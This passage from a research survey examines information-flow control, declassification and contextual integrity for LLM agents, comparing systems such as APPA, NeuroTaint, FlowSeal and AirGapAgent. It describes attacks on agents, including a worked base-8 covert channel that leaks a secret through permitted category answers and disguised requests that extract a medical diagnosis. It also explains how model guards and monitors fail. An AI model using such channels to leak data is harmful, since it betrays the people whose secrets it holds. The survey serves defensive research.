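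An agent can prevent label creep by opening a temporary branch before it reads a restricted file. The branch starts with a copy of the main context, reads the file, and returns one value from a fixed list, and software then deletes the branch. The returned value can still be false if the file contained an attack, and a choice among *n* values can carry log₂ *n* bits about the file. The value has its own label, so sending it to someone who lacks permission to see it requires approval. Even if the main agent never sends the value, an observer may learn something from how the agent acts on it.

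APPA checks labels before a call as well as after it. In its designers' example, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one operation. A monitor that considered only the agent's current label would allow the call and raise the label only after the email had gone. APPA decides whether to allow the call using both the agent's current label and the label of the data the tool will read.

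APPA guarantees that no data go to an unauthorised recipient without a recorded approval, provided that the labels, tool descriptions and transformations are correct. Its designers state that this is weaker than noninterference. Across 6,600 test episodes, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes with protection. If those episodes were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23%, and real attackers would look for weak points instead of sampling at random. How often an authority approves a harmful request matters more to the firm. A model or a tired employee who wrongly approved one request in 100 would undo much of the protection.

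### Tracing influence after the event

Other researchers treat creep as a problem of evidence, and try to establish which sources affected an action after an agent has finished. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tools. It looks for three kinds of influence:

- **Copied or paraphrased content.** NeuroTaint looks for hidden markers that it added to the source, overlapping strings and similar meanings. For long documents, it compares one passage at a time.
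- **Influence on a decision.** If no content matches, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral.
- **Memory.** NeuroTaint saves the origin of each stored note, so it can connect a note from one session to a report written days later.

The check on decisions addresses a kind of leak that explicit secrecy does not cover, but its result is an estimate. The judge does not rerun the agent, and its confidence score is self-reported rather than a measured probability. The judge also considers sources one at a time. If two emails each told an agent to forward a file, removing either one would leave the other, so the judge might clear both.

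Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information from the source reaches or influences the sensitive call. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES.

| Detector | Flows found (of 200) | Flows missed | False alarms (of 200) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 92 | 106 | 0.522 |

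The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flows found, and a perfect score is 1. Ten of NeuroTaint's misses involved content that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory, and three involved influence on a decision. Most false alarms came from outputs that covered the same topic as the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

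The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself. A detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would score 0.67, well above the baseline. The baseline raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because it failed to recognise their tools. The real FIDES labels each call based on everything the model has read, so it would treat a call prompted by an untrusted web page as untrusted. It would raise more false alarms than NeuroTaint, but it should not miss influence on decisions within a session. NeuroTaint and the baseline performed almost identically on two older benchmarks, which score unsafe actions instead of information flow.

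NeuroTaint gives up the guarantee entirely. It audits logs offline, taking about a quarter of a second per run, and blocks nothing. It can report that information from Oil Company-A's file influenced an email to Ben only after Ben has received the email.

NeuroTaint's false alarms would also matter more in an office than on the benchmark, where half the scenarios contain a real flow. If the firm's assistant handled 10,000 requests and ten involved a forbidden flow, NeuroTaint would find about nine of the ten at its TaintBench error rates. It would also raise about 800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 90 would be real. A second model can filter the alarms. On TaintBench, adding Claude Opus 4.6 as a reviewer removed all the false alarms, but the combined system missed 21 of the 200 flows.

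### Labels that measure amounts

In all these systems, a label either applies or doesn't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing these labels with soft labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each source. An answer might carry 0.01 bits about Oil Company-A's file and three bits about the staff calendar, and a policy could allow Ben to read it because it reveals so little about the file. The proposal draws on quantitative information flow, which measures leaks in bits, as Denning and Morgenstern did for databases.

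The position paper lists two other possible approaches. Researchers could remove or alter inputs and measure the effect on what the agent does, which the search by Siddiqui and colleagues already does in a simple form. Or they could study the model's internal workings until they could describe them faithfully as an algorithm, then track labels through that algorithm as through an ordinary program. The paper presents all three approaches as open research problems. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a Columbia University project that estimates how strongly one passage influences another, is an early attempt at measurement.

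Soft labels would reduce creep because a document with almost no influence would add almost nothing to the label. But an average can hide a serious leak. Suppose the takeover target is one of about a million companies, so identifying it takes 20 bits. An assistant that names the target in one answer out of 1,000, and reveals nothing in the rest, leaks an average of 0.02 bits per answer. A policy based on the average would probably allow this, so it would need a separate limit on the worst single answer.

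Small leaks also add up, as with the true-or-false answers in FIDES, so the system would have to keep a running total for each reader. Errors in the estimates could add up too. If each estimate were too low by 0.01 bits, the total after 1,000 answers could be too low by ten bits, enough to narrow a million companies down to about a thousand. To turn soft labels into a guarantee, researchers would need a proven upper limit on each leak that holds even when an attacker has written part of the context.

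## Language models that remove secrets from text

Precise label tracking removes restrictions that a text never needed, but some texts that contain secrets still have to reach readers with lower labels. The firm might want to publish its average fee, for example, which depends on what each client pays. In *Declassification* (2009), Sabelfeld and Sands give similar cases. Statisticians may need the average salary from a database of secret salaries. A seller of information has to release it once the buyer has paid. Even a login program that rejects a password reveals that the guess was wrong. Noninterference forbids all of these, because a change in the secret changes what an outsider sees. Almost every useful system therefore has to declassify something, and its designers need a way to limit each release.

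### What is released, by whom, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands group declassification rules by whether they control what information is released, who releases it, where in the system it is released, or when. A rule that controls only one of these leaves the other three unrestricted.

| Question | Example of a rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What is released? | At most four digits of a card number per purchase | An attacker can ask for different digits each time |
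| Who releases it? | Only the owner named in the data's label | An outsider may influence the owner's decision |
| Where in the system? | Only one approved program | That program may release too much |
| When? | Only after the buyer has paid | The buyer may receive more than he paid for |

The question of what is released has an exact mathematical form. Suppose a policy allows a program to release *f*(*s*), some function of the secret *s*. The program obeys the policy if, for any two secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

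*f*(*s*₁) = *f*(*s*₂) implies that an outsider sees the same output for both.

If *f* returns only whether a number is odd or even, the outputs for 4 and 10 must be identical, but those for 4 and 5 may differ. If *f* is a constant, the condition becomes noninterference.

This definition does not account for how long an attack takes. A program that compares a secret with a user's guess reveals one yes-or-no answer at a time, but a user with enough guesses can find the whole secret. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that, under this definition, allowing such comparisons is equivalent to allowing the secret itself to be released.

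### Releases that an attacker cannot influence

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition on who controls a release: an attacker must not be able to influence it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a program much like this one:

```
if x: y = declassify(z)
```

Here *z* is secret and *y* is public. The release is not robust if an attacker can set *x*, because the attacker then decides whether *z* becomes public. It is also not robust if the attacker can change *z*, for example by making the system copy a different secret into it.

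The formal test compares a passive attacker, who only observes the system, with an active one, who also interferes with it. If the passive attacker cannot distinguish two secrets, the active one must not be able to either. The test therefore involves four runs, one for each combination of secret and attacker, whereas noninterference compares two, according to notes from the University of Oregon. Zdancewic also states the idea in terms of trust, requiring that everyone whose restrictions a release weakens trust the decision to make it.

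Suppose a language model prepares a sanitized version of Oil Company-A's file for Ben. If Ben's request is in the model's context, his wording may affect which details the model leaves in, so the release is not robust. An instruction planted in one of the file's emails could have the same effect. The firm could avoid both problems by using a fixed prompt and sanitizing only files that no outsider has written to.

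Complete robustness is often too strict, so Myers and colleagues also define a weaker version that gives endorsed data limited influence over what is released. Under it, the firm could let Ben choose from a fixed list of prepared reports. Neither version ensures that a release is sensible. For example, a program that publishes Oil Company-A's entire file every morning is robust because no attacker affects what it publishes.

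### Guards between networks

Rules about where a system may release data often add a declassifier label between high and low. Information may flow from high to the declassifier and from there to low, but never directly from high to low. In military networks, a machine called a guard fills this position as the only route from a classified network to a less classified one. The guard typically checks a message's label, confirms that its format is approved and searches it for forbidden words. If these checks are inconclusive, a human reviewer may decide whether to release the message.

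A guard can be dependable when messages have a narrow format. If a message may contain only a ship's identifier, a time and a position rounded to the nearest degree, a short program can check every field. Prose is much harder to check, because a forbidden fact can appear without any forbidden word. A program on the high side could hide data by choosing between synonyms, and the message would look ordinary to a reviewer. Sabelfeld and Sands list a related principle for definitions of declassification, that permitted releases must not mask other leaks.

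A guard is safe only if no message can go around it and it recognises every message it should stop. If the guard is a language model, engineers can still prove the first condition from the design of the network, but they need experiments to test the second.

### Removing names is not enough

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) provides the most favourable evidence for models as sanitizers. In its method, a model infers personal details from a text, and those inferences guide the rewriting. In the Reddit comment that placed its writer in Melbourne, for example, such a method could replace "hook turn" with "turn", whereas a tool that looks for names and addresses would leave the phrase alone. In tests with 13 models on real and synthetic online texts, the method protected privacy better than commercial anonymizers and kept the texts more useful. The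 50 people in an accompanying study consistently preferred the texts anonymized by language models.

This shows that models can outperform older tools, but not that their output is safe to publish. The test measures what a model can infer from a text, so a stronger model might recover more. An attacker may also know things about the writer that do not appear in the text.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, gave their simulated attacker some of this outside knowledge. The attacker has a collection of sanitized records and knows three facts about one person, perhaps from social media or personal acquaintance. The test works as follows:

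1. A language model splits the person's original record into single facts. The software picks three at random and rewords them.
2. A search model looks for each of the three facts in the sanitized records, and the record with the most matches becomes the attacker's guess.
3. A language model compares that record with the original, fact by fact, and scores how much of the original information it still conveys.

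The last step compares meanings because earlier evaluations often looked only for shared wording and missed facts that had been rephrased. One set of records consisted of the patient descriptions that begin each question in MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. After Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal identifiers had processed these descriptions, 74% of the information was still exposed to the attack.

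Xin and colleagues also tested synthetic text, which a model writes after training on the private originals. Synthetic records need not correspond to real ones, but 48% of the information was still recoverable. Adding differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much any one record affects the result, gave the strongest protection. But the quality of the text fell by 36%, as measured with GPT-4o, and the synthetic patient descriptions were less useful for answering the exam questions than no description.

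The 74% is a share of information, not of patients identified, and the patients come from exam questions. Some of the surviving information is also the medical detail that makes a record worth sharing. But an attacker who already knows three facts about a patient can use them to find the right record and learn the rest. Xin and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on leakage, so a poor score proves that a method failed, but a method that scores well may still be unsafe.

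### What Brewer and Nash assumed

These results cast doubt on Brewer and Nash's assumption that a company's information can be disguised well enough that everyone in the firm can safely read it. If the disguise fails, they can all learn the company's secret.

Clients are easier to identify from sanitized text when the conflict-of-interest class is small. Suppose the sanitized dataset contains the sentence "One of our oil clients is planning a takeover". The firm has only two oil clients, and Ben has read Oil Company-B's file, which mentions no takeover. He can infer that the client is Oil Company-A. With ten oil clients he would still have nine candidates, but one more detail, such as the location of the target, might leave only one. The same sentence could be safe to show to a new employee but not to Ben, because he has read Oil Company-B's file.

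*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) objects more generally that a program needs a specification of what counts as private before it can redact private information from free text. No such specification exists, because what counts as private depends on context outside the text. Sanitization can remove particular items and reduce the risk by some unknown amount, but it cannot guarantee privacy. In the earlier formula, nobody can write down the function *f* that describes a properly disguised client report. Brewer and Nash's theorem about sanitized information may be correct, but a language model does not satisfy its assumption merely by producing text without names.

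### Ten answers and a nine-digit number

One alternative is to release narrow answers instead of edited prose, as FIDES does with its output types. This makes *f* easy to specify, because a program can check that each answer is one of a few permitted options. Suppose a quarantined model sorts emails into eight categories, such as "invoice", "complaint" and "meeting request". Each answer carries at most

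log₂ 8 = 3 bits,

so ten answers carry up to 30 bits. The number of possible sequences of ten answers is

8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824.

There are 1,000,000,000 nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zeros, so ten answers are enough to encode any of them. Nine answers allow only 134,217,728 sequences, which is too few.

An attacker who controls the quarantined model through a planted instruction can use this capacity by numbering the categories from 0 to 7 and writing the secret in base 8. For example, 123,456,789 becomes 0726746425, and each digit selects the category for one email. Every answer fits the schema, and a person reading the list sees ten emails in ordinary categories. If the model can also fail to answer, each email has nine possible outcomes, and ten emails can carry up to 31.7 bits.

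A schema therefore limits the leak from each answer, but limiting the total requires a budget. If the firm allows 12 bits from Oil Company-A's file, the software can release four such answers and must then stop. It must keep the count across sessions and use a single count for readers who might share their answers. A refusal caused by an exhausted budget is safe because it depends on the number of earlier answers and not on the secret. The card-number rule fails because it has no such budget. It allows four digits per purchase, so an attacker can collect all 16 digits in four purchases.

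These figures are upper limits, and an honest model that sorts emails may reveal almost nothing about an account number. But the budget limits only the amount of information revealed, not its importance, so the firm still has to decide which questions it will answer.

### FlowSeal: a check on every outgoing message

A schema doesn't help when an assistant has to write a normal email or contribute to a shared document. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which uses a language model as a guard for such messages. In the paper's main scenario, an assistant can read a man's mental-health diagnosis, and his former wife contacts the assistant to try to obtain it.

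Most earlier defences tell the assistant in its prompt when to refuse. SPR, a method that alternates between searching for better attacks and better defensive prompts, produced one of the most elaborate of these prompts. It tells the assistant to check who sent each request for information, then ask the data's owner for consent and wait for a reply. But the model still determines whether a message counts as a request for information.

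Shim and colleagues designed three attacks that exploit this weakness without injected commands. The first presents the disclosure as a contribution to joint work. The second asks the assistant to tidy a list of true and false statements, and the entries it keeps reveal which statements are true. The third uses one channel for the request and another for the disclosure, so neither looks suspicious alone. In each case, the assistant treats the task as routine and never starts the consent procedure.

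FlowSeal handles a message in these steps:

1. Before the assistant starts work, the owner or an automatic rule registers each sensitive record, along with the people who may receive it. This information comes from sources such as an email's sender field or a document's access list, and not from a model's opinion of what is sensitive.
2. When the assistant calls a tool that writes or shares data, conventional code stops the call and identifies the recipient.
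3. If the owner has approved the recipient, the call goes ahead. If the recipient is on a list of forbidden contacts, the call fails.
4. For any other recipient, the code collects the registered records that this person may not receive. An isolated model compares them with the proposed message and replies "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

The comparing model does not receive the conversation, so an attacker cannot influence it directly with a story about an emergency or joint work. From startup, FlowSeal treats every registered record as already read by the assistant, so nearly every message to an unapproved recipient goes to the comparing model. The assistant's prompt describes these checks and allows it to request the owner's consent.

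### Which part is proved

Shim and colleagues prove a theorem about FlowSeal. Let *c* be content derived from a protected record and *d* a recipient without permission to receive it. The system can write *c* to *d* only if

declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE,

where "declassify" is the comparing model's decision. The proof is short, because by design every write passes through this check. It establishes the first claim about a guard, that nothing goes around it. The second claim, that the guard recognises what it should stop, appears in the theorem only as an exception: the guarantee holds unless the comparing model wrongly replies "SAFE".

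The theorem also assumes that someone has registered every sensitive record. In one test, FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered. The tools must also work correctly, and developers must classify them correctly, because the code does not check calls to tools outside its lists of reading, writing and sharing tools. For example, developers must classify a tool that deletes entries from a shared page as a writing tool, or the tidying attack could avoid the check.

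The published algorithm handles consent by adding a recipient to the approved list "for" particular records, but it then allows every write to that recipient without checking the content. Software that followed this literally could treat consent to share one record as consent to share all of them, so the approval has to apply to each record separately.

FlowSeal's releases are also not robust in Zdancewic and Myers's sense, because an attacker who cannot address the comparing model directly can still influence the message it examines, for example by supplying text for the assistant to copy. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their tests do not show what happens if that text contains instructions for the comparing model.

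The comparing model's refusals depend on the protected records, so they could leak information. The same is true of any filter that consults the secret. FlowSeal asks its model for a one-word answer so that no explanation can reveal a record, but an attacker can still learn something from which messages FlowSeal blocks.

### How much leaked

The tests used 105 scenarios from SPR, with three runs of each. The table shows the average share of sensitive items that leaked under SPR's fixed-procedure prompt and under FlowSeal.

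| Attack | SPR's prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure as joint work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Disclosure through what remains on a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure in separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

One passage by Shim and colleagues gives 38.5% for the last attack under SPR's prompt, but their results table and introduction support 43.8%. The attacks that SPR itself found leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% under the same prompt. A defence can look strong against the attacks its designers searched for and still fail against a different kind. A simpler SPR prompt leaked less under all three new attacks, at 13.3% to 54.7%.

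FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% across the study's eight sets of attacks, with the highest figure on ConVerse, a separate benchmark of conversations. Results were similar when Shim and colleagues changed the assistant's model, with FlowSeal leaking 0.5% to 1.9% under the joint-work attack.

On harmless requests, FlowSeal completed 72.4% of tasks, close to the 75.9% completed by the best baseline, the simpler SPR prompt. The fixed-procedure prompt completed only 44.7%. None of these tasks required the assistant to share anything sensitive. In a separate test, where the owner was ready to consent and sharing was the correct outcome, FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences tested. This was mainly because the assistant asked for consent less often with FlowSeal. The firm would notice the difference whenever a client had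 agreed to let an adviser share a document.

Shim and colleagues also disabled or changed parts of FlowSeal to measure what each contributed under the joint-work attack.

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions to the assistant about the checks | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No check on writes | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Comparing model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
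| Comparing model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The last two rows show that without the comparing model's judgement, the code either completes no tasks or leaks about a quarter of the sensitive items. The zero completion rate is partly due to the test's design, in which every recipient was unapproved and the owners ignored requests for consent.

Two other figures are hard to reconcile with the claimed guarantee. Shim and colleagues describe the instructions to the assistant as not critical to security, but removing them raised leakage from 0.5% to 8.8%. Leakage probably rose because an assistant without good instructions proposes more dangerous messages, which gives the comparing model more chances to make a mistake. A version that blocks every write to an unapproved recipient should leak nothing, but it leaked 1.3%. Either some data bypassed the check or the language model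 that scored the tests misjudged some runs. Under either explanation, differences of about one percentage point mean little.

A smaller test used real Gmail and Notion accounts. The tidying attack leaked 34.7% of items under PrivacyChecker and 0% under FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker is a defence in which a language model gives advice that the assistant can ignore. But a leak counted only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word, so the test could not detect paraphrase, which Shim and colleagues report elsewhere is the comparing model's main weakness.

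They also acknowledge that an attacker might split a fact across several messages, each of which looks harmless to the comparing model. This is the same problem as the ten narrow answers, except that there is no simple way to count the bits in prose. The software could at least show the comparing model everything the same recipient has already received, much as a database auditor keeps a record of past answers.

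### The claim about FIDES

Shim and colleagues argue that FIDES would be vulnerable to their attacks because they believe its language model does all the policy enforcement. But in the planning-loop algorithm that Costa and colleagues give, the model only proposes the call, and conventional code checks it against the policy. Shim and colleagues also did not run FIDES in their experiments, so they have no measurements to support their claim.

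FIDES's response to the attacks would depend on its policy. If it applied the permitted-readers policy to every call, it would block the assistant from writing the diagnosis to a page that the former wife can read, however she worded the request. Under the more lenient policy from its own tests, it could allow the write if the context counted as trusted. The stricter permitted-readers policy would also block harmless advice the assistant wrote after reading the diagnosis, because the advice would inherit the diagnosis's label. FlowSeal can allow that advice, but only by relying on a model to recognise that it is harmless.

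## Contextual integrity: judging each flow by social norms

A list of approved recipients cannot take account of circumstances. In FlowSeal's main scenario, the assistant should keep a man's diagnosis from his former wife. But if he collapsed at her house and she was on the phone to an ambulance crew, most people would want her to know the diagnosis. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that centres on such circumstances. Helen Nissenbaum set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) as an objection to public surveillance. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres, and argued that information should move according to the norms of the sphere it belongs to.

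### Five parameters and a context

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context, such as healthcare, education or the workplace. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, because many flows are appropriate and some are obligatory. Tenants tell building owners about their finances, and citizens report their earnings to the tax authority, without loss of privacy.

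Five parameters describe a flow.

| Parameter | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | A patient |
| Recipient | A doctor |
| Subject (the person the information is about) | The same patient |
| Type of information | Symptoms |
| Transmission principle (the condition on the flow) | In confidence |

The theory identifies people by their roles. A doctor who is also the patient's neighbour may learn about the symptoms only as a doctor. Consent is one of many transmission principles, which also include notice, reciprocity, sale and legal compulsion. Leaving out a parameter can hide what has changed. For example, a street camera removes reciprocity, because people on the street can see a passer-by who sees them but can't see who is watching through the camera. Defending the camera on the grounds that any passer-by could see the same people leaves out this change.

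A flow that breaks an established norm is only provisionally a violation, since the new practice may be better than the old one. Nissenbaum compares the two by their effects on the people involved, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the context. For example, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Protecting health can also justify overriding a patient's wishes, as when doctors report a contagious disease to health officials. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms because they may represent a settled compromise. She accepts that critics may call this naive, since some norms survive only because they suit the powerful.

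The theory covers information about people, such as the directors, staff and patients who appear in the firm's files, so it does not apply directly to Oil Company-A's takeover plan.

### Norms as logical formulas

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed parts of the theory in temporal logic, which can state conditions on past and future events. Nissenbaum was one of the four authors. As Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, outlines the model, a knowledge state *k* records which person knows which attribute of which other person. If *p*₁ sends *p*₂ a message *m*, the new state is

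*k*′ = *k* ∪ ({*p*₂} × content(*m*)).

The recipient now knows everything in the message. The model also records the roles people hold, and a context is a group of roles. A history is a sequence of knowledge states, roles and actions. Norms are conditions on histories.

There are two kinds of norm. A positive norm permits a message *if* a condition holds, and a negative norm permits it *only if* a condition holds. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, summarize how they combine. A message must satisfy at least one positive norm (φ⁺) and every negative norm (φ⁻):

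send(*p*₁, *p*₂, *m*) ⇒ (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, has norms of both kinds. One clause lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. Another requires the patient's authorization before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. A hospital that sends such notes to another doctor for treatment satisfies the first clause but breaks the second, unless it has authorization or an exception applies.

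The 2006 logic could not express the purpose of a disclosure, although privacy laws often depend on it. DeYoung and colleagues added purposes, ordered so that giving a blood test counts as a kind of treatment. They then formalized large parts of HIPAA and of GLBA, a US law on financial privacy. They left out sections that do not regulate particular transmissions, such as an instruction that agencies "establish appropriate standards".

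Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, give a simplified norm in this extended logic. A hospital or other health organisation may send someone's health information to another only if the recipient is that person's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the person has already consented. In slightly adapted notation:

```
for all p1, p2, m, q, t, time:
  send(p1, p2, m, time) and tagged(m, q, t)
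  implies
     not attr_in(t, health_information)
     or (inrole(p2, doctorOf(q), time) and purp(m, treatment))
     or there is an earlier time at which
        consents(q, sendaction(p1, p2, (q, t)))
```

In the second line, *p*₁ sends *p*₂ a message containing attribute *t* of person *q*. The message complies if *t* is not health information, if *p*₂ is *q*'s doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if *q* has consented. Software can check most of this against message logs and staff records, but Datta and colleagues leave `purp`, the purpose of the message, to a human expert.

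### Two flows that the labels get wrong

Suppose Bank-A's finance director has medical treatment on Thursdays. She tells the firm in confidence so that its advisers will not arrange meetings then, and the dates go into Bank-A's file, which is labelled {Ana, Ben}. Oil Company-B then asks Bank-A for a loan, and Ben negotiates on the oil company's behalf. He asks the assistant for the dates so that he can press for better terms when the director is likely to be exhausted.

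Suppose Oil Company-A's file, labeled {Ana}, contains a report that several workers at a drilling site fell ill after exposure to a chemical. The law requires anyone who holds such a report to send it to the public health authority within a day.

| | Treatment dates | Illness report |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The firm, as adviser to Bank-A | The firm, as adviser to Oil Company-A |
| Recipient | Ben, as negotiator for Oil Company-B | A public health officer |
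| Subject | Bank-A's finance director | Workers at the site |
| Type of information | Dates of medical treatment | Symptoms and exposure |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for scheduling only | Required by law |
| Label | {Ana, Ben} | {Ana} |
| Result of the label check | Allowed | Blocked |
| What the norms say | Forbidden | Required |

In the first case, the permitted-readers policy allows the request because Ben is on the label. The Chinese Wall also allows it, since a bank and an oil company do not compete. Noninterference holds too, because Ben receives nothing above his own label. All three checks work as designed, but none of them takes Ben's reason for wanting the dates as an input.

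The five parameters cover the problem only indirectly, through Ben's role and the condition on which the director shared the dates. Nissenbaum reports that Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter, use, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Her reason is that a company can acquire data by buying the company that holds them, even if norms would restrict or prohibit a transfer between the two. Similarly, if Ben read the dates last month to schedule a meeting and remembers them during the negotiation, there is no new flow to check against labels or norms.

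In the second case, someone could declassify the report by adding the health officer to its label, which would allow the assistant to send it but not ensure that it does. A check that blocks bad outgoing emails can't detect that a required one was never sent. Benthall and Cummings (2024) stress that contextual integrity recognises both positive and negative rules about flows. The extended logic can state the duty directly: if the firm receives such a report at time τ, it must send the report to the authority between τ and τ + 1 day. To enforce the rule, software has to track the deadline and alert someone before it passes.

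### How far richer labels could go

Labels can hold purposes. Instead of a set of readers, the label could be a set of pairs, each consisting of a reader and a purpose. The join is still the intersection. Suppose the firm combines the treatment dates with a text that Ana may use for scheduling or for setting fees:

{(Ana, scheduling), (Ben, scheduling)} ⊔ {(Ana, scheduling), (Ana, fees)} = {(Ana, scheduling)}

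These labels form a lattice, and existing label trackers could handle them with few changes. When Ben asks for the dates, the software looks for the pair (Ben, negotiation), doesn't find it and refuses. The firm could add roles and transmission principles in the same way, but the labels would become more restrictive faster because two texts could differ on each added condition.

The lattice cannot verify a stated purpose. If Ben says he is scheduling a meeting, or an injected instruction contains that claim, the check passes even if the claim is false. Consent and roles are easier to verify because the system can use records, but they change over time, so it has to look them up when it checks the label, much as it does with Ana's row in the Chinese Wall model.

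Labels work better than logic for rules about passing information on. Under one GLBA clause, a company that receives customer data from a bank may generally pass the data to an unrelated company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. The rule for the second transfer refers back to the rule for the first, so DeYoung and colleagues had to extend their logic to handle definitions that refer to themselves. Taint tracking achieves a similar effect by keeping the original label on the data.

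Labels are harder to use for controlling inferred information, such as the takeover Ben worked out from records he was allowed to read. Nissenbaum repeats a story of Ruth Gavison's in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him had committed murder. Another guest later greets the priest and mentions being the first person to confess to him. The two remarks together identify the guest as a murderer, though neither does so alone. Contextual integrity can treat this conclusion as a new type of information with its own norms, even though everyone at the party was allowed to hear both remarks.

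Labels work better than norms for data that have no obvious meaning. Nissenbaum sees mouse clicks and raw location coordinates as a serious challenge to her theory, because norms apply to meaningful types of information, such as grades or symptoms, and these data don't yet belong to any type. A label can restrict who reads the coordinates from Ana's phone before anyone works out that she has been to Aberdeen.

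### AirGapAgent: choosing the data before the conversation

An early agent design put the judgement about norms in a separate model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, considered an assistant that holds a user's personal data and talks to outside parties, some of whom try to extract more than they need. If Ana asks the assistant to book a flight to Aberdeen, the design would work like this:

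1. Ana gives the task and a general instruction about privacy, such as to share only information that helps with the task.
2. A model called the minimizer selects the data that the task needs, such as Ana's name, travel dates and card number.
3. A second model receives only those items and talks to the airline.

Suppose the airline's chatbot claims that new security rules require every passenger to state their medical history and the reason for their trip. A single assistant with access to all the user's data might comply. The second model in AirGapAgent has neither piece of information, so it cannot reveal either, whatever the chatbot claims.

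In tests on synthetic user profiles, the design scored about 90% on both privacy and task completion, while attacks of this sort cut a baseline agent's privacy score by about 50%. More complex data and different privacy instructions affected privacy much less, by around 5% to 7%. The tests date from 2024 and used models that have long been surpassed, but the reason the design resists the attack does not depend on the model's age.

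As with a guard between networks, conventional software can ensure that the second model receives only what the minimizer selected, but a language model decides what to select. Bagdasaryan and colleagues left open whether that judgement could support meaningful guarantees. But if the minimizer works only from Ana's request and her instructions, the outside party cannot influence the selection. The release is then robust in Zdancewic and Myers's sense, even when it is mistaken. That protection weakens if the task changes during the conversation. If the airline legitimately needs to know about a wheelchair, someone has to decide whether to release that fact, and by then the airline has had a chance to argue for its release.

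Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2024) kept the judgement closer to the point of disclosure. In their design, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) describe it in *Position*, "information flow cards" help an agent assess whether to share something with an outside party. The cards structure the model's judgement rather than replacing it as a label check does. Eight annotators rated which flows were appropriate, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues asked them to reflect the population's expectations instead of their own preferences.

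### Newer benchmarks and training

Tests of contextual privacy have moved from asking models for opinions to observing what agents do, according to *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which extends such tests beyond text. ConfAIde and CI-Bench, both from 2024, use invented scenarios and ask a model whether a flow is appropriate. GoldCoin and PrivaCI-Bench take their standards from laws such as HIPAA. Later work looks at agents carrying out tasks, and *Privacy in Action* (2025) studies the gap between what models judge appropriate and what they do. That gap matters for the firm because an assistant could correctly call Ben's request improper and still include the treatment dates in a briefing note.

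Several newer benchmarks cover situations like the firm's. *CIMemories*, by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), tests whether models with persistent memory respect contextual integrity. Memory makes the problem harder because the assistant can save the director's treatment dates while scheduling a meeting and bring them up in a later negotiation. *CI-Work* (2026) covers agents inside companies, and *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. *AgentCIScope* (October 2026) is another benchmark for agents.

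Other researchers are trying to train better judgement into the model. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan and colleagues (2025) have models reason about the norms and train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of training to legal compliance in *Context Reasoner*. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) examines whether a model's internal representations already encode privacy norms, and tries to steer the model's behaviour by altering those representations.

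Better training would reduce mistakes, which is useful wherever a model has to make the decision. But it cannot provide a guarantee like LLMbda's, which holds whatever the model writes. A reward also reflects somebody's view of which flows are appropriate, so a model can learn that view perfectly and still be wrong about the norm. And a model that judges ordinary requests well may still fail when someone manipulates it. In the FlowSeal tests, even a prompt with a careful consent procedure often failed when attackers disguised what they wanted.

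### The charge that researchers misapply the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that most of this work uses the vocabulary of contextual integrity without applying the theory. They checked nine works on language models, including AirGapAgent, against Nissenbaum's four main claims.

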